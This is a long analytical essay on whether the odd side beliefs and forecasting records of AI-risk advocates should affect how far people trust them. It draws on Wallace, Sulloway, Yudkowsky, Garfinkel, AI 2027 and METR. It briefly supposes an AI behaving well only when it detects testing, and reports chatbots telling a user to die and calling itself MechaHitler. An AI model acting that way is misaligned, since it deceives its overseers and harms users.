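Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, is the closest example of what the critics have in mind. NZ Skeptics' *The Life and Times of a Scientific Heretic* (2003) reports that his later causes included spiritualism, opposition to vaccination, and phrenology, the practice of judging people's minds from the shape of their skulls. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *In Darwin's Shadow*, phrenology and spiritualism damaged his scientific reputation. He was already trying out phrenology on his pupils as a young schoolteacher in the 1840s, well before he thought of natural selection. But he also campaigned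 for women's rights, which few people now think eccentric, and in 1870 he won a bet against a flat-earther by demonstrating the Earth's curvature on a canal. His biographer Michael Shermer attributes both the good and the bad causes to a single "heretic personality".

Newton took alchemy seriously. Strevens, in *The Knowledge Machine*, reproduces a diagram of the secrets of the philosophers' stone that Newton copied from an alchemical text. The interest was also less peculiar then than it would be now, since Robert Boyle, one of the founders of chemistry, shared it. Calling it an odd belief relies on knowledge that nobody had in the 1680s.

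Margulis made a mistake in the same paper as her great success. She argued that three parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Biologists now accept this for mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and for chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plants. Hardly anyone accepts it for the third part, the whip-like tail that some cells swim with. Biologists could tell the good claims from the bad one by looking at DNA, without needing to form an opinion of Margulis.

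A critic's likely mistake depends on whether a scientist's strange views came before or after their major discoveries. Anyone who dismissed Newton for his alchemy, or Wallace for his phrenology, would have missed some of the most important ideas in the history of science. Mullis and Pauling took up their strange views after their discoveries, so the danger with them was trusting them too much. A cancer patient who took vitamin C because Pauling had a Nobel Prize in chemistry was relying on his success in a different field. When doctors at the Mayo Clinic tested the treatment, they found no benefit.

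Most of these scientists' successes were in fields where they had worked for years and others could check the results, and most of their errors were elsewhere. Serge Lang, a distinguished mathematician, fits the same pattern. In *On two blog posts of Jerry Coyne*, Aaronson recalls that Lang spent much of his later life denying the link between HIV and AIDS. This didn't make his algebra textbooks less reliable, since readers can check the proofs. If the pattern holds, a machine-learning researcher is more likely to be right about how a model learns than about whether a frozen brain keeps its memories. But whether AI could overpower humanity is only partly a question about machine learning, and no one has been able to check the answer.

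These cases can't show how often people with odd beliefs are right, because everyone in the table was chosen for a success. The table leaves out the thousands of people who believed in spirits or vitamin C cures and discovered nothing, and the many great scientists who had no strange opinions. The odd beliefs of famous people are also more likely to become known, since journalists will ask a Nobel laureate about almost anything.

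### Who accepts new theories?

The historian of science Frank Sulloway assembled a much larger sample for his book *Born to Rebel* (1996). According to Mendelsohn's *Abel Strikes Back*, the sample covered 3,890 participants in 28 scientific revolutions. Historians rated how far each person had accepted or rejected the new theory.

Sulloway wanted to know why scientists with the same evidence reach different conclusions. In *How Is Personality Formed?* (1998), he gives the example of John Gould, the ornithologist who studied Darwin's Galápagos birds. Gould knew far more about the birds than Darwin did and corrected many of Darwin's mistakes. Darwin was stunned by what Gould told him and became an evolutionist, but Gould remained a creationist. Sulloway concluded that their personalities explained the difference, and that being a younger sibling was the best predictor of a radical personality.

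By Sulloway's figures, later-born scientists were 4.6 times as likely as first-borns to support Darwin. But they also tended to support phrenology, as the biologist Lewis Wolpert noted in *Why your youngest are truly revolting* (Times Higher Education, 1996), and Sulloway says that younger siblings backed most of history's lost causes. First-borns were 3.3 times as likely to support the germ theory of disease, but they also gave more support to spiritualism. Each group therefore favoured at least one theory that succeeded and one that failed. If Sulloway is right, someone open to radical ideas might have accepted evolution, but might also have accepted phrenology.

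These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show that the same individuals accepted both theories. Wallace believed in both evolution and phrenology, but he is only one example.

In *Sources of Scientific Innovation* (2009), Sulloway later divided new theories into four types, including radical ones such as Copernicus's and conservative ones such as eugenics, and reported that different kinds of people support each type. If so, willingness to defy experts is not a single trait, and a critic would have to say which type AI risk belongs to before using Sulloway's data against people who believe in it.

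Wolpert and Mendelsohn think Sulloway classified theories to suit his thesis. James Watson and Francis Crick were both first-borns, and Sulloway treated their discovery of DNA's structure as puzzle-solving instead of a radical innovation. He called germ theory conservative, though it transformed medicine, and Mendelsohn suspects he did so only because Louis Pasteur was politically conservative.

In *The Mystery of Born to Rebel*, Harris describes three failed attempts, including her own, to reproduce Sulloway's summary of earlier research on birth order and personality. Sulloway counted 72 findings in his favour, and she could find only 52. Harris had a rival theory of personality to defend, but she also cites a study of 7,582 young adults in Zurich that found almost no connection between birth order and personality. On the historical data, she quotes the sociologist Jeremy Freese and his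 colleagues, who point out that Sulloway had already begun to build his argument when he interviewed the historians in person. He could have influenced their ratings without meaning to.

So birth order may well explain nothing. The finding that each group accepted a mix of good and bad theories is more believable, because it was inconvenient for Sulloway, but it depends on the same ratings. The data also can't provide a base rate for unorthodox claims, because his 28 revolutions are ones that historians thought worth remembering.

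### Yudkowsky's poll

Yudkowsky agrees that contrarians are a mixed group, and in 2009 he proposed a way to sort them. *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* begins with two people who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. One has learned enough physics and probability theory to see why its supporters call it the simpler theory. The other has heard that every imaginable world exists and thinks it would be cool if Jesus were Batman in one of them. Yudkowsky expects the first to be right about other disputed questions, and the second to be more likely than most people to believe in homeopathy.

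His method for telling such people apart has four steps:

1. Write a long list of contrarian views.
2. Ask ten thousand educated people what they think of each.
3. Choose as anchors a few questions whose answers you are certain of.
4. See what the people who got the anchors right think about everything else.

His anchors were atheism, many-worlds and the rejection of philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. (Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical.) He left out cryonics because it involves guesses about society and questions of value. As an example, he said that if people who got all three anchors right turned out to be much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, a supposed low-temperature source of nuclear energy that most physicists reject,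 he would look into it more carefully. He had never heard of anyone conducting such a poll, and he said that he preferred to examine the arguments themselves.

The method is sensible if the anchors are right. A teacher who knows the answers to ten questions can find the best pupils and then ask them about the eleventh. But if the answer key is wrong, the teacher will pick the wrong pupils and won't be able to detect the mistake from their answers.

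Suppose a poll of 1,000 contrarians finds that 400 accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Of those 400, 70% believe in cold fusion, compared with 20% of the other 600. From the same data, someone who assumes many-worlds is true will trust the first group more and take cold fusion more seriously, while someone who is certain it is false will trust the second group more and take cold fusion less seriously.

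The result also depends on how sure you are of the anchor. Say you start by giving cold fusion a 5% chance. You think the poll should raise this to 25% if many-worlds is true, and lower it to 2% if many-worlds is false. If you are 95% sure of many-worlds, your new estimate is

0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 24%

If you give many-worlds only a 15% chance, the same sum comes to about 5%, and the poll has taught you almost nothing.

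Few specialists are anywhere near 95% sure of many-worlds. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 15% of researchers favoured it but only 3% were also confident in it, according to figures that DrChinese, a physics-forum member, posted in *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*. Support was slightly higher among philosophers, 19% of whom favoured it in a survey quoted in *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*.

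Yudkowsky could answer that most physicists are wrong about this. His description of the careful believer includes correctly judging that the physicists who mock many-worlds can't be trusted. But then a person has to agree with Yudkowsky about physics to count as a good judge under this method. Ann reasoned about Beth in the same way, and a critic can do so just as easily. If the anchor were "cryonics doesn't work", the poll would favour people who reject cryonics, and many AI-risk advocates would fail.

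Readers raised some of these problems at the time. One asked how many-worlds could be an obvious choice for anybody who can't follow the mathematics. Someone replied that the anchors have to be true but don't have to be easy. Another reader warned that people who wanted to seem rational would now claim to hold the right views, and the answer was that nobody should use these anchors to poll LessWrong readers. That is good advice, since many of them learned about many-worlds from Yudkowsky. But it also means that we can't use the method with these anchors to assess the community that produced so many of the AI-risk advocates.

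A better answer key would use questions that were disputed when people answered them and that evidence has since settled. A pollster could have asked biologists in 1970 where mitochondria came from, waited for the DNA evidence, and then listened more to those who had been right. Nobody would need to trust the pollster's own opinions. The method would also become an ordinary check of track records, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence a novice has.

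### A source of ideas or a source of probabilities

Scott Alexander thinks people pay too much attention to a thinker's mistakes. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), he imagines a black box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and half as important as relativity. He says this box would be the most valuable object in the world, and guesses that it would still be pretty good if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true. He sees original thinkers the same way. One excellent idea makes them worth reading, and readers can discard the bad ones, as physicists did when they kept Newton's gravity and ignored his Bible codes.

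Alexander also suspects that the good and bad ideas have the same cause. Newton saw patterns that everyone else had missed, and a person that sensitive to patterns will sometimes see one that isn't there. Early opponents of gravity also thought it was occult nonsense. One of Alexander's modern examples was Steven Pinker. He told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over his comments on AI that their respect didn't matter, because Pinker could still offer arguments they might not have thought of.

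The rule works when ideas are cheap to test. Suppose a laboratory can test each of the box's hypotheses for $10,000, and one in a thousand leads to a drug worth $100 million. A thousand tests cost $10 million, so the laboratory makes an average profit of $90 million on them. Its staff can test a hypothesis without believing it, and the 999 failures cost the laboratory only money.

Suppose a box produces claims, one in a thousand of which is true, and one of its claims is that AI will kill everyone by 2040. Someone has to decide today how worried to be, and no laboratory can test the whole claim in time. If that person knows only the box's success rate, they should give the claim a probability of 0.1%, because they can't test it first and discard it if it's false.

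Alexander accepts much of this. He says that if someone has had 99 stupid ideas and then one that seems good, the good one is more likely to have a flaw you haven't noticed. He advises people who, like Goldman's novice, can't tell when a writer is wrong to read somebody with a record of representing the conventional wisdom correctly.

One commenter had used the same argument to persuade people to keep listening to an unreliable thinker, and regretted it. The commenter pointed out that groups need to know whose conclusions they can build on, and that a manipulative person can mislead even someone who is only looking for ideas. Alexander mostly agreed, and said he had been thinking of books, not of meeting people.

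A researcher and a television viewer can therefore reasonably treat the same AI-risk advocate differently. Suppose the advocate suggests that an AI system might behave well only while it detects signs that people are testing it. A researcher can check this with an experiment, so it doesn't matter whether the advocate also believes in cryonics or ghosts. The viewer wants to know how likely AI is to kill her, so she needs someone whose probability estimates are usually about right, even if that person has never had an original idea.

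Alexander's defence also applies only to people who come up with new ideas, and most AI-risk advocates have accepted someone else's. Wolpert made a similar distinction when he complained that Sulloway's evidence was all about who accepted new ideas, not who had them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom can say that original thinkers will make a few wild mistakes, but a computer scientist convinced by their arguments was judging ideas. If that scientist's judgments are usually wrong, originality doesn't excuse them.

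## What does the record of AI-risk advocates show?

The television viewer can look for someone with reliable probability estimates by checking people's past estimates. An AI forecast that has come due tests the forecaster's judgment about AI, whereas a cryonics contract is a bet on a different subject and has no result yet.

Even a fairly short record can outweigh a side belief. After learning of the contract, the viewer thought there was one chance in three that the computer scientist was careful. Suppose he has also made 20 yes-or-no predictions about AI, and that careful people get 70% of such predictions right while credulous people get 50%. If he got 15 right, the likelihood ratio in favour of his being careful is

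(0.7 / 0.5)¹⁵ × (0.3 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 12

and the chance that he is careful rises from 33% to 86%. If he got only 10 right, it falls to 8%.

Few advocates have a list like this. Most have written essays with vague or distant predictions, so someone has to decide afterwards which ones to count, and that person usually already has an opinion of the advocate.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, answered that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimate more than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, also takes AI risk seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and called that extremely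 high.

Two of his examples are predictions that were clearly wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also designing a programming language called Flare for this project, and announced that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

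A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and using little computing power to write an AI that then rewrites itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since proved central. Garfinkel adds that Hanson also erred in praising Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

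In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari writes that Yudkowsky claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity no later than 2010. This overstates the prediction. In the passage that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky gives 2010 as the latest date for the technology to appear, not for humanity's destruction. He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, and hoped that a superintelligence would come first. He was still badly wrong, since no such technology existed in 2010.

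Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it is unfair to hold a 20-year-old's opinions against a man in his forties, especially since he had long ago disowned everything he wrote before about 2002. One compared it to digging up a high-school essay. Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison, because very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. The old belief also closely resembles the present one. Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky never publicly reckoned with these failed predictions is weaker, because Yudkowsky had written obliquely about a teenage futurist who got his dates wrong, though he didn't explain what the mistake implied for his forecasts about AI.

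### How Garfinkel chose the examples

Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start. In later reflections on the post, he said that reading old papers and mailing lists had left him thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He then wrote down the first examples that came to mind. When he realised he couldn't show they were typical, he dropped the claim that they were and added warnings instead of doing a full count.

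He also conceded that his main thesis, about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, was "importantly under-supported". He had listed evidence against Yudkowsky without weighing it against the points in Yudkowsky's favour, such as having developed many of the first arguments for AI risk. He said he might remove the example about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice, because two commenters had shown him a more charitable reading. But he stood by his claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

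That seems about right. Someone who gets 90 of 100 predictions right still has ten misses, which is enough for a damaging post. So the examples don't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. They are better evidence of how he goes wrong, because in all the clear misses he expected too much, too soon, and was too sure of it.

An AI safety researcher objected in the comments that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly made no big claims. On this view, readers should follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's thinking but correct for his overconfidence, perhaps by halving his probabilities.

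Another commenter illustrated why the exact numbers matter. Suppose a charity can reduce the chance that a pandemic causes human extinction. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone first, the charity's work matters in only one possible future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in one in two, so the same donation is 5,000 times as valuable. A donor choosing between charities therefore needs more than a general direction. The viewer is in a similar position, since she already knows that some clever people are worried and wants to know how worried to be.

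### Zombies and other people's subjects

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made an inference much closer to the one about cryonics in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). Yudkowsky had sounded convincing on subjects the blogger knew nothing about, such as quantum physics, but seemed confident and completely unreasonable on almost every subject the blogger did know. The blogger concluded that Yudkowsky's opinion deserves no significant deference on any subject.

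This is a sensible way to test a source. If you can check only a few of someone's claims, and most of those are wrong, you have reason to doubt the rest. But the test works only if the claims you check resemble the rest and you judge them correctly. The blogger's examples come mostly from philosophy, and the blogger decides which are wrong.

The main example is the zombie argument against a purely physical account of consciousness. Yudkowsky rejects the argument, and rejecting it was one of the anchors in his proposed poll. The blogger finds the argument convincing but says that many smart people disagree with it. So Yudkowsky's conclusion, which plenty of philosophers share, can't be the error.

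The blogger's better complaint is that Yudkowsky misreported what his opponents think. He attacked people who believe zombies are possible for being committed to epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on anything. But the encyclopedia article he linked to says they needn't hold that view. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, commented on the post that he accepts the possibility of zombies without accepting epiphenomenalism. Readers can confirm this mistake without having an opinion about consciousness, and someone who gets his opponents wrong in philosophy may also do so on AI.

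The blogger also attacks Yudkowsky's doubts about animal consciousness and his theory of rational decision. The theory is unorthodox, but Nate Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein have defended a version of it in an academic journal. A reader who counts it as a blunder is taking a side in an unsettled dispute, as Ann did when she thought less of Beth for her views about souls.

The blogger is much more cautious about AI itself, calling it a genuine risk and admitting that the technical questions are beyond the blogger's ability to judge. For those questions, the essay relies on Jacob Cannell and Garfinkel. Cannell, who has studied neuroscience and graphics chips, thinks that most of Yudkowsky's key assumptions about the limits of computing are wrong. Garfinkel compiled a list of failed predictions, which the blogger repeats, so the essay adds no new evidence about the track record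 to Garfinkel's.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, made a wider complaint in a 2017 essay defending what he called epistemic modesty. He argued that people should generally adopt the balance of expert opinion, giving their own view no special weight just because it is theirs, and that rationalists greatly overestimate how often they can do better than experts. The misreading of Chalmers is a good example of what worried him. His advice is harder to follow on AI risk, where the experts disagree. Like Garfinkel, he was criticising his own community, so the viewer can't assume that everyone in it shares Yudkowsky's confidence.

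### A tournament with the questions fixed in advance

Scoring forecasts works better when the questions were set before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

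The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions were about AI. Three covered tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

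| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. This is some evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but a single fact, that language models were improving faster than people thought, could explain all four results. Counted as one observation, the results favour the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but they aren't.

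The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts more so. The experts may have done better on AI because they expect most technologies to advance quickly, not because they had any special knowledge of AI.

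Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the existing trend. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, for which such rules work well.

These experts came from several fields and weren't all worried about AI, so the table compares specialists with generalists rather than believers with sceptics. The institute also made a more relevant comparison, checking whether participants who forecast more accurately gave higher or lower chances of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who feared extinction showed neither better nor worse short-term judgment than people who didn't.

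The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast by AI-risk advocates. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The 2021 forecast anticipated $100 million training runs, American controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step before they answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that you could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history"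 of the years that followed. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the 2021 post is public and dated, so anyone can check its predictions.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the assessment and helped write the scenario, raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. An AI Futures Project update that summer gave a range of 70 to 90%.

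| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard programming test (SWE-bench Verified) by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The gap was 0 to 2 months |
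| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | The gap was about seven months |
| China begins merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | It hadn't, as far as the authors could tell |
| The leading company can keep out organised cybercriminals by mid-2026 | The authors think Anthropic and OpenAI fall short |

The predictions about technology and money were rather more accurate than those about governments and security. The forecasters call public interest in AI their biggest numerical error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. They may have, but forecasters who grade their own predictions can always question the measure when they miss.

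The percentages depend on such choices too. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. They preferred the least flattering method because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. *AI 2027 Tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a public tracker, run by someone unconnected with the authors, that gives evidence for and against each claim in the scenario. It is a useful check, although its verdicts are partly calibrated against the authors' own grades.

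### The surprise of November 2026

The scenario's central claim is that AI will speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. For most of 2025 and 2026, this speedup seemed to be running late. By early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the full automation of coding to 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Then METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They judged this to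 be five months ahead of the scenario.

One can check roughly why. The scenario's text applies its speed-up only to better algorithms, which it says account for about half of AI progress, while the other half comes from more computing power. It has AI making the algorithmic half about 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Overall progress would then be

0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.45

times as fast as without AI, and 1.7 is well above that.

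This is a success for people whom critics had accused of telling science-fiction stories, but their own model failed to anticipate it. Less than three months earlier, even under the model's most aggressive version, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They had published a fast scenario, grown more cautious during 2025, and then found that they had been too cautious. They now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

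Readers shouldn't put too much weight on one measurement. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR didn't write the scenario, and it saw internal data that no earlier forecaster had.

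For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people predicted that year's developments. They expected AI to score 88% on the same programming test by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Both the survey and the scenario therefore overestimated progress on that test, but the scenario's revenue forecast was much closer.

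The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* left that prediction open in mid-2026, but found that revenue was behind the essay's forecast. Aschenbrenner had sketched about $100 billion a year, and the most generous count was $60 billion. So at least two well-known forecasts from these circles were roughly right about the direction of AI but expected some developments too soon. Neither was nearly as far off as Yudkowsky had been in 2001.

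### Being early

Many advocates point out that, when most people thought the subject absurd, they predicted AI would become one of the most important issues in the world, and it has. Garfinkel himself thinks Yudkowsky has probably done a lot of good by getting people to take the danger of AI seriously.

Noticing an important question early is an achievement, but it doesn't show that someone has the right answer. Garfinkel gives the example of the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The first person to take it seriously when others scoffed isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. Pioneers tend to be attached to their ideas, and some were early only because they were overconfident and would have believed the idea on much less evidence than a careful person needs. Garfinkel still thinks people should usually give pioneers' views some extra weight, since pioneers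 have had longer to think.

The pandemic is another favourite example. In February 2020, writers on LessWrong and related blogs were telling readers to prepare for a serious outbreak, weeks before most Western governments closed schools or offices. This is relevant to AI because the writers took an unfamiliar danger seriously while respectable people were telling them not to panic, and because it soon became clear who was right. But it is a single remembered success, and it doesn't show how often the same blogs published warnings about outbreaks that stayed small. It is also weak evidence that the writers can judge the size of a risk, since stocking up on food is sensible even if there is only a 10% chance of needing it.

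### From capability to extinction

Even if the viewer decides that the advocates have predicted what AI can do better than most people, she still has to ask what that implies about whether AI will kill anyone. The chance of disaster is the chance that very powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a disaster if it does.

Say she started with a 10% chance that AI will surpass humans by 2035 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, which gave an overall figure of 2%. If she raises the first number to 60% because of the record, the overall figure rises sixfold to 12%, and she has to trust the advocates only about the pace of technology. But the record gives her no reason to change the 20%. Someone who thinks engineers will be able to control such machines can accept every successful forecast in *AI 2027* and keep the second number close to zero.

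She also can't learn much from past predictions of extinction. Everyone who reads them is alive, so every prediction whose date has passed has failed. Survival is strong evidence against a forecaster who was 99% sure of extinction, but almost no evidence against one who gave it a 5% chance, because that forecaster also expected people to survive. Shariatmadari mentions Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, but notes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. That is true, and it is a good reason not to treat Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast as evidence that AI is safe, but it isn't a reason to believe his present forecast.

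Predictions about how AI systems will behave are more useful, because they bear on the second number and people can check them before any disaster. *AI 2027* makes a few, including that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler. Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible miss, because users had provoked only part of the behavior. If it was a miss, they had expected AI to behave better than it did.

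## What does it cost to dismiss people for their odd beliefs?

Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Checking a forecaster's record can take days, while hearing that they have signed up for cryonics takes seconds, so a quick rule for ignoring some of the people who make strange claims can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The drawback is that some true claims are never investigated.

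### A thousand claims

Suppose a foundation receives 1,000 unorthodox claims, of which 10 are true. Its reviewer can find out whether a claim is true by checking it thoroughly, and every check takes the same amount of time. To save time, she ignores anyone who has odd beliefs on other subjects. As a result, she rejects 95% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones.

That leaves about 54 claims to check, 4 of them true. She has saved about 946 checks and lost 6 truths. Compared with checking everything, she comes out ahead only if finding a truth is worth less than

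946 / 6 ≈ 158 checks

If a check costs $10,000, that is about $1.6 million. She should use the rule if a typical truth would be a slightly better glue, but not if it would be a cure for a common cancer. Under the rule she makes about 13 checks for each truth she finds, so if a truth is worth less than the cost of 13 checks, she should throw all the letters away without checking any.

The answer also depends on how well odd beliefs separate false claims from true ones.

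| False claims she rejects | True claims she rejects | Checks saved | Truths lost | Rule beats checking everything if a truth is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 942 | 2 | 471 checks |
| 95% | 60% | 946 | 6 | 158 checks |
| 95% | 90% | 949 | 9 | 106 checks |
| 60% | 60% | 600 | 6 | 100 checks |

In the last row, the rule works no better than discarding letters at random. Nobody has measured these percentages for cryonics customers. Psychologists have found only modest links between odd beliefs and poor reasoning, so the rule's actual performance may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The rule is easier to justify when true claims are rarer. If only one claim in 1,000 were true, the limit in the second row would rise from 158 checks to about 1,580.

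Of the 946 claims she ignored, 6 are true, which is about 0.6%. Each claim had a 1% chance of being true before she applied the rule, so she has learned very little about whether the ignored claims are false.

She could also skim the rejected claims. Suppose skimming a claim takes a twentieth of the effort of a full check, and that half of the true claims and 2% of the false ones then seem worth pursuing. Skimming all 946 takes as much effort as 47 full checks, and fully checking the 22 that seem worth pursuing brings the total to 69. She recovers 3 true claims, at 23 checks each. If skimming works even half as well as this, ignoring people outright is usually a mistake.

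### Papers that journals turned away

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero studied what gatekeepers at medical journals miss by following 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. According to Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the three journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals later published 757 of those. The 14 most-cited papers were all among the rejects, and editors had turned down 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

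But the journals rejected nearly everything. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from those that were eventually published, they would have expected to get only one of the top 14, and would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. So the study gives no sign that editors could recognise the very best papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them. Editors did better than chance with ordinary papers, since the ones they accepted and the ones reviewers liked tended to be cited more. Siler and his colleagues also accept that some of the rejected papers may have suited specialist journals better.

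Ecologists seem to lose less when journals reject papers. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked authors about the history of 10,580 papers. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers later received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. The survey covered only papers that were eventually published, so it left out any that discouraged authors abandoned. For the papers it did cover, rejection mainly delayed publication, by about 234 days each time.

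Scientists can recover from a rejection because the next journal makes its own decision. If ten editors each reject 60% of true claims, and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given true claim is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten use the same rule about the author, they all reject the same claims, and the chance is 60%. Similarly, one viewer who ignores a computer scientist because of his cryonics contract does little harm, but if every newspaper, ministry and funder ignores him for that reason, he has no one left to approach.

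Neither study looked at authors' side beliefs, though another study, of *Science* and *Science Advances*, comes slightly closer. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that acceptance rates varied much more with authors' status than with their sex. This may be because famous names influenced editors or because famous scientists write better papers.

Svante Arrhenius is a well-documented case of a scientist whose teachers misjudged his work. He proposed that salts dissolved in water split into electrically charged particles. His examiners at Uppsala gave his 1884 thesis a poor grade, because most chemists thought that atoms couldn't gain or lose a charge. He sent it to chemists abroad, some of them took it up, and in 1903 he won a Nobel Prize for it. Arrhenius is first on a popular list of ridiculed mavericks. Scott Alexander checked the first ten names in *Learning To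 Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) and wasn't very impressed by the list as a whole.

The examiners objected to Arrhenius's theory, not to his other beliefs, but he later adopted an odd one. In the 1900s he argued that starlight pushes living spores through space and that life on Earth may have come from them. Few biologists have ever accepted this. He had already calculated, in 1896, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. That is higher than most modern estimates, but the effect is real. Anyone in 1910 who ignored Arrhenius because of his belief about spores would have missed one of the first accounts of global warming.

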